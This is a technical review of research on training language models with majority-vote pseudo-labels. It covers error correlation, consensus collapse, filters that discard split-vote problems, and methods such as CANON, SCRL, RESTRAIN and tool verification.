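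A training update is like a walk in which true answers lead north. Each problem with a right label moves the model 1 meter north. A quarter of the problems have wrong labels, and each of these moves it 2 meters east or west instead. Over a batch of 100 problems, the model moves 75 meters north instead of 100, so its northward movement shrinks by 25%.

The sideways movement depends on how the 25 errors are related. If each is equally likely to point east or west, they mostly cancel, leaving a typical distance of 2 × √25, or 10 meters. If they all point east, they add up to 50 meters.

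| Problems in the batch | Meters north | Meters sideways, random errors | Degrees off course | Meters sideways, shared errors | Degrees off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 34 | 2 | 34 |
| 100 | 75 | about 10 | 8 | 50 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | about 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 34 |

A larger batch averages out random errors but not shared ones. In real training, even a correct label produces changes that are mostly specific to its own problem, and only a small part of each change points in a common direction. For the model Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the common part begins to dominate at about 37 to 50 problems per batch.

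They then measured the two updates on the same sampled solutions, using five models from the Qwen and Llama families, and compared the updates' directions by cosine. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they oppose each other. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. The errors from wrong majorities were no more aligned with one another than the effects of a random reward.

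The researchers also corrupted true rewards to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. They flipped rewards either at random or, for the same share, by length, rejecting the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the cosine similarity between each update and the true update for one model.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
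|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values above 1 are measurement error. Random flips make the update smaller but don't change its direction, because they affect right and wrong solutions equally. If each reward has a 30% chance of flipping, a correct solution gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.3, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

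The length rule favors short solutions on every problem, so its errors add up. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the update that true answers would give. If a panel of judges shares a bias, such as the tendency to choose "contradicts" that Kohli found, its errors could likewise damage a trained model more than a larger number of unrelated mistakes would.

These results explain the early success of majority rewards, but they don't show that majority rewards are as good for training as rewards based on true answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's votes on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on true answers. The errors at different steps were also slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would.

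The experiment also ended long before the point at which SRT collapsed. SRT used only 16 problems per step, so errors had less chance to cancel within a batch, although unrelated errors can also cancel from one step to the next. Once a model starts to favor "1" on every problem, its errors follow the same rule, and a larger batch no longer cancels them.

### Charts on which the model agreed and was wrong

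Majority labels can also fail within a single round of training. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested them on questions about charts. A program drew each chart from known data, so the researchers had the right answers. It also redrew each chart in eight styles that varied the colors, fonts or plotting software without changing the answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, answered the question for each of the eight versions. Its most frequent answer was right about 70% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these majority answers to 250 questions about bar, line and scatter charts, and also tested it on pie charts and charts with logarithmic scales.

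After each of the five runs of the experiment, the eight answers agreed more often on the chart types left out of training, but the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. It also fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the chart types used in training. On scatter charts, where the majority answer had often been wrong before training, the model gave its wrong answers more consistently.

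Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the result to how the model's errors are distributed. They measure this by a number L:

L = share of answers that are wrong / share that give the most common wrong answer.

If 40% of a model's answers are wrong and 30% of all its answers are the same wrong answer, L is 1.33. If the wrong answers are split evenly among ten alternatives, L is 10. The most common wrong answer can't have more than 1/L of the votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right.

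When the majority was wrong on these charts, the typical L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so a wrong answer could win up to 67% to 75% of the votes. On AIME 2024, the most frequent answer from Zuo and colleagues' starting model accounted for only 16.6% of its answers. Wrong answers can vary less on chart questions because most ask for something other than a number, such as which bar is tallest or whether a trend is rising.

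Training on agreement also tends to lower L, because it concentrates the model's answers on whichever one is already most common. A large majority then becomes weaker evidence that the answer is right.

This warning is based on one model, one chart generator and a small training set. Some of the loss on pie charts may have come from fine-tuning on other kinds of charts, regardless of how those charts were labeled. Khanbayov and Kurban also note that a similar method had improved results on natural images, so majority labels don't always harm models that read images.

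### Learning from the winning solution

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favor of training on majority answers. In its method, CANON, a model writes 32 solutions to each problem. CANON picks the most frequent answer and, among the solutions that reached it, the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

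A frozen copy of the model then takes the chosen solution as a reference and predicts each next word in all 32 attempts. The model in training receives only the problem and learns to match those predictions, so it gets guidance on every word of every attempt instead of one reward per attempt.

Training with CANON on the 83 problems of AMC 2023 raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on those problems from 66.0% to 76.5%. TTRL reached 70.3% and took nearly seven times as much computing time. When Gkountouras and colleagues chose reference solutions that matched the true answers instead of the majority answers, accuracy was 76.9%, so the majority's mistakes lowered accuracy very little. They lowered it more on the science questions in GPQA, where accuracy was 54.6% with CANON and 62.5% with true answers.

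The trained model also solved some problems that the original model never solved. The original model failed 12 of the 83 AMC problems in all 32 attempts, and the trained model solved 4 of those 12 at least once. After training on each test, the number of problems solved at least once rose from 17 to 20 of 30 on AIME 2024 and from 14 to 19 of 30 on AIME 2025. The number did not rise on GPQA.

These are small numbers, and another 32 attempts by the original model might have solved some of the same problems. But in a fresh sample of 64 attempts per AMC problem, the trained model solved more problems than the original, no matter how many of those attempts the researchers counted.

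If a model never finds the right answer to a problem, its majority answer to that problem is wrong. Any improvement on that problem must come from elsewhere, most likely from training on other problems, as Wilson and colleagues' account predicts. Training on AMC alone also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.5% to 39.5%.

Gkountouras and colleagues sorted 1,493 results from three models by the state of the original vote.

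| Most frequent answer | Share of votes | Problems | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | under half | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right | half or more | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong | under half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong | half or more | 41 | −3.0 points |

The method helped most when the right answer got the most votes but not a majority, a case that a strict consensus filter would discard. It did harm only when the model was confidently wrong, which was rare. About a quarter of the most frequent answers were wrong, but fewer than 3% were both wrong and received at least half the votes.

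CANON's success supports the use of majority solutions more than the use of majority answers. Accuracy on AMC reached 69.5% when the frozen copy was given only the majority answer, without the solution, and 69.9% when it was given a worked solution to a different problem. Most of the gain came from providing a relevant line of reasoning, which can be useful even if it contains a mistake.

### When wrong answers line up

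The results are consistent if the damage from wrong majorities depends mainly on how similar the errors are. In the math experiments, the errors at first differed from problem to problem, and few had strong support. The chart model more often gave the same wrong answer to every version of a chart. In SRT, the model's errors were scattered at first, but long training on agreement led it to repeat the same one.

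This explanation is partly an inference. Wilson and colleagues measured how errors correlate across problems, while Khanbayov and Kurban measured how much wrong answers to the same question agree with each other. A model could be confidently wrong about many charts for unrelated reasons, and those errors might still cancel. Nobody has yet measured the updates in the chart experiment.

Sampling more solutions doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this error from errors caused by drawing too few samples. They conclude that a builder generally can't detect the first kind without outside evidence.

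The model's earlier training matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on math, science and graph puzzles. Rewards based on a model's own outputs worked for Qwen in math and science, where it had been trained heavily, but failed for Qwen on the graph puzzles and for Llama in all three areas. Llama could learn from such rewards after further training on math text and worked reasoning. Most of the successes described above also involve Qwen models, so they may not carry over to a model with less training in the subject.

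Researchers disagree about whether to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels prevented collapse with little downside, and CANON also relies on a frozen copy of the model. When Gkountouras and colleagues let that copy change along with the model, training collapsed within a few steps. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the starting model produced far less of the true update than labels from the current model, although they were nearly as accurate.

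The two findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from a single update, whereas Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over a long training run. A model may learn less from frozen labels at each step, but it can't change them by giving more uniform answers.

The reward rises during a collapse, so a builder can't rely on it to reveal a problem. For failures like SRT's, counting the different answers a model gives across a batch of problems works better and needs no answer key. Ye and colleagues found that this count fell as accuracy did. The count could miss a failure like the one on charts, where a model may settle on a different wrong answer for each question. Detecting that failure requires some problems with known answers, though perhaps not many, since 1% of DAPO was enough to show when to stop training.

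## What is lost when split-vote problems are discarded

Shafayat and colleagues prevented a collapse by training only on problems where the model's most frequent answer had a large share of the votes. But a split vote on a math problem usually means that the problem is hard for the model, so a filter like theirs removes hard problems first, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

### The hardest problems go first

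Developers who generate math problems with a language model often ask a model whether each problem can be solved, and drop the ones it rejects. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, tested such a filter on MATH-500 and found that it rejected 30% of the 500 problems, all of which are genuine.

| Difficulty level | Problems | Rejected as unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 14% |
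| 2 | 90 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 49% |

This filter relies on one model's judgments, so the table doesn't measure what a vote would discard. But the table is good evidence that a model can mistake a hard problem for a broken one. The filter's model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solves about 84% of problems like these, so it must have rejected many that it could have solved.

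In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in MetaMathQA, then a popular training set. Its builders had used GPT-3.5 to generate solutions to existing math problems and kept those that ended in the reference answer. This left 51.1% of the hardest problems with no solution. The hardest level was the largest in the original set, but only 10.5% of the new solutions were for problems at that level.

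The builders had drawn the same number of solutions for every problem, which wasn't enough for problems GPT-3.5 rarely solved. Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling on the hard ones. With a little over 100 attempts per problem, a small math model found the right answer to 90% of MATH-500. The researchers built one training set with up to 40 correct solutions per problem, and another with more solutions for harder problems, up to 192. Models trained on these sets did better on six math benchmarks than models trained on about the same number of solutions collected in the usual way. GPT-3.5 is out of date, but the same loss can occur with any model on problems it rarely solves.

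MetaMathQA's filter compared each solution with an answer key, whereas a consensus filter compares solutions with one another. The difference is large for hard problems. At the success rate reported for the tetrahedron problem, eight attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one that matches the key, but only a 42% chance of giving the right answer at least half the votes.

Tong and colleagues' remedy requires an answer key. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer, but only a developer with the answer key can identify it.

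### What the discarded problems were worth

Seegmiller and colleagues also measured how filtering affected a trained model. They generated 150,000 problems, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solve each one three times, and applied several filters. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on one solution per remaining problem. The scores are average accuracies on grade-school and competition math. For the last column, they cut every training set to the size of the smallest.

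| Rule | Problems kept | Score, all kept problems | Score, 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| At least two agree | 90,000 | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| A model judges the problem solvable | 70,000 | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| No filter, first solution | 150,000 | 73.0% | 69.6% |
| No filter, majority answer if there is one | 150,000 | 73.7% | 69.8% |

With training sets of equal size, the rules gave nearly the same score. Problems on which the samples agreed were not noticeably better for training, so the filters lowered the score mainly by leaving fewer problems to train on. For Yin and Shi's preference pairs, however, training on agreed pairs worked better than training on an equal number of unfiltered ones.

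The second and last rows differ only in 60,000 problems on which the three solutions gave three different answers. The researchers used the first solution to each problem, and since at most one of the three can be right, the first is right at most a third of the time on average. Adding these mostly wrong solutions still raised the score by 1.7 points. They may have helped because a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps.

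The accuracy of the solutions still matters. When Seegmiller and colleagues had a weaker model write them, the trained model's accuracy fell by 7.1 points on competition math, although it rose by 2.6 on grade-school math. They reported the best of ten saved versions of each model, so differences of less than a point mean little. The experiment is good evidence against requiring all three answers to agree, at least when a developer has the budget to train on every problem.

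### The risk in a weak majority

The case for discarding split-vote problems is stronger when the majority answer determines the reward. False majorities become more common as problems get harder. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that their share rises sharply from MATH-500 to the AIME 2024 competition problems. A low vote share is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. In Gkountouras and colleagues' results, the most frequent answer was wrong 59% of the time when it had less than half the votes, but about 4% of the time when it had at least half.

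A common reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can make weak majorities more dangerous. For each problem, it subtracts the average reward of the group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, worked out what this does to majority rewards. If a share f of the attempts gives the winning answer, those attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average reward is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so the push toward each winning solution is

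(1 − f) / √(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f) / f).

The push is about 2.6 when the winner has one vote in eight and 0.58 when it has three in four. The last column of the table shows the push multiplied by the number of winning solutions.

| Votes for the winner, out of 32 | Push on each winning solution | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.65 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 13.9 |
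| 32 | 0 | 0 |

When the majority is weak, each winning solution is reinforced more strongly, but there are few of them, so their total reinforcement is smaller than in an even split. The danger is that four solutions, which may have won by chance, get almost as much total influence as 24 that agree. The effect also depends on the algorithm. *Magistral* describes a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation. The reinforcement of each winning solution is then proportional to 1 − f, so it is 3.5 times as strong at one vote in eight as at three in four, instead of 4.6 times.

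The worst case is a test on which nearly all of the model's majority answers are wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on majority-vote pseudo-labels for AIME 2025, which was such a test, its accuracy fell to zero as its answers came to agree. But Wilson and colleagues found that wrong labels do little harm as long as their errors don't follow a consistent pattern across problems, so weak majorities don't always have this effect.

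### Using a weak vote without trusting the winner

Several methods keep problems with split votes but change what the model learns from them. Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, rewards the most frequent answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 attempts, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. If the most frequent answer doesn't meet both conditions, SCRL rewards no answer.

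SCRL can still rule answers out. It penalizes an answer if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing the solutions that led to it. The second condition protects answers that the model reaches rarely but confidently. A problem with a split vote can therefore teach the model which answers to avoid, even when the right answer is unknown.

Yan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to measure what each contributed. The table gives results for the language model Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on each test's questions without the answers.

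| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| Ordinary majority rewards | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| SCRL, always rewarding the top answer | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| SCRL, without penalties for unlikely answers | 1.2% | 37.7% |

The method in the last row is the closest to a plain consensus filter, because the model gets no label from a weak vote. It did worse than ordinary majority rewards on both tests. Withholding the label helped on the harder test only when combined with the penalties. These differences are small in absolute terms, since AIME 2025 has 30 problems and a gain of 5.8 points equals fewer than two problems.

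A strict threshold can also leave a model with too little to learn from. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with ordinary majority rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the necessary physics knowledge and that its correct answers split the vote because it rounded them differently or wrote them in different forms. SCRL then found no winning answer on many problems. A larger math model did better with SCRL, reaching 41.6%, while with ordinary majority rewards it peaked at 14.5% and then declined.

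*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats every answer the model gives as a possible label, with more weight on answers with more votes. A right answer with a minority of the votes can therefore still earn some reward. If the top answer has fewer than 3 of 16 votes, the method treats all the attempts as wrong and makes them less likely. It also gives each problem a fixed weight, based on how often the starting model's answers agreed, so that disputed problems count for less.

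Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 math problems and tested it on six benchmarks, four in math and two mostly in science. One of the methods they compared was Shafayat and colleagues' consensus filter.

| Training method | All six benchmarks | Four math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| Majority rewards, all problems | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| Majority rewards, strong majorities only | 42.8% | 40.4% |
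| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| True answers | 51.4% | 49.0% |

The filter barely improved on majority rewards, while RESTRAIN gained about nine points across the six benchmarks and came close to training on true answers. It was still 2.9 points behind true-answer training in math, the subject of the training problems. With a second model, it trailed true-answer training by 3.8 points across the six benchmarks.

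Yu and colleagues also tried ignoring the problems with the weakest votes instead of penalizing the attempts. This performed about as well as leaving out this part of the method, which averaged 42.1%, and they conclude that discarding such problems does no harm. The comparison supports a mild filter over training on weak majorities, but suggests that a plain filter gives up most of what the penalty gained. The penalty needs careful tuning, because accuracy fell sharply when the researchers doubled its strength or applied it to every problem whose top answer had fewer than five votes.

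A model can also vote twice. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, take one set of samples, temporarily train a copy of the model away from its favorite responses, and take a second set from the copy. They choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares:

2 × (first share) × (second share) / (first share + second share).

The method favors answers that keep their support when the model has to look for alternatives. An answer with 50% of the first vote and 10% of the second scores 0.17, while one with 30% of each scores 0.30. On average over eight benchmarks, the method improved on ordinary majority rewards by only 0.7 and 1.0 points for two Qwen models, and by 3.6 points for a small Llama model.

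These methods all depend on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds outside evidence. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it, and checks whether the output matches the solution's answer. A solution that passes counts as five votes instead of one. If ten solutions give a wrong answer and fail the check, and three give the right answer and pass, the right answer wins by 15 votes to 10.

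Giving extra votes to solutions that passed a check raised a small math model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with ordinary majority rewards to 20.8%. Across five models and three tests, this method beat ordinary majority rewards in all 15 comparisons. Counting only the solutions that passed was less reliable, because the check was right only about 73% of the time and would discard correct solutions, just as filtering by an imperfect vote does.

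The tool can be something other than Python. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, ordinary majority rewards lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while accuracy rose to 78.5% with a program that checks logical statements. The approach is limited to questions that a program can check, and developers have the least need for a vote on those questions.

### Keeping problems that a model sometimes solves

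When developers have true answers, they often do the reverse and discard problems on which every attempt agrees. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same reward. Attempts that all give the same answer are either all right or all wrong, so a model trained with GRPO on true answers would learn nothing from any problem that a unanimity filter keeps, if both use the same attempts.

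When Mistral's developers trained the model described in *Magistral*, they looked for problems of middle difficulty and removed those that a model solved too easily or not at all. The final difficulty filter, which also removed problems with suspect answer keys, reduced 501,000 problems to 38,000.

Whether a problem counts as impossible depends on the model that tries it, which gave Mistral another reason to use a stronger model for the final selection. Mistral believed a weaker model would have discarded many difficult but sound problems.

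*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from two models for different purposes. It generates new problems on topics where the model in training does poorly, and a strong reasoning model answers each one several times. It keeps a problem only if at least half of those answers agree, which suggests that the shared answer is right, and uses that answer as the key. The model in training then tries the problem, and *SwS* keeps it only if the success rate falls in a middle range, such as 25% to 75%, because mixed results suggest that the model still has something to learn.

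A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on eight math benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for one trained for the same number of steps on the original problems. The comparison tests the whole method, including the new problems, so it doesn't show how much either filter contributed.

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of difficulty more directly. The researchers generated math problems with intended answers, had Gemma-2-9B try each problem 16 times, and kept the problems it solved between 10% and 90% of the time. To look for flawed problems, they compared the intended answers with those of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harder the problems were for Gemma, the more often the two answers differed.

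The harder problems were still better for training. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on sets of equal size, with one successful solution per problem. With about 33,000 problems, Gemma's accuracy on MATH was more than 2.5 points higher after training on a set it had solved about 20% of the time on average than after training on one it had solved about 80% of the time. Harder problems helped in sets of about 8,000 or more, but not reliably in smaller ones.

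Every solution in these sets had reached the intended answer, and Havrilla and colleagues had already removed the problems that Gemma never solved, which were most of those generated in their main runs. The result therefore supports keeping problems that a model solves occasionally, even if some are flawed, but it does not support keeping those it never solves. Using the hardest problems as examples for generating new ones worked less well than using the original human-written set. The researchers suspect that flawed problems were mistaken for difficult ones and then used to generate more flawed problems.
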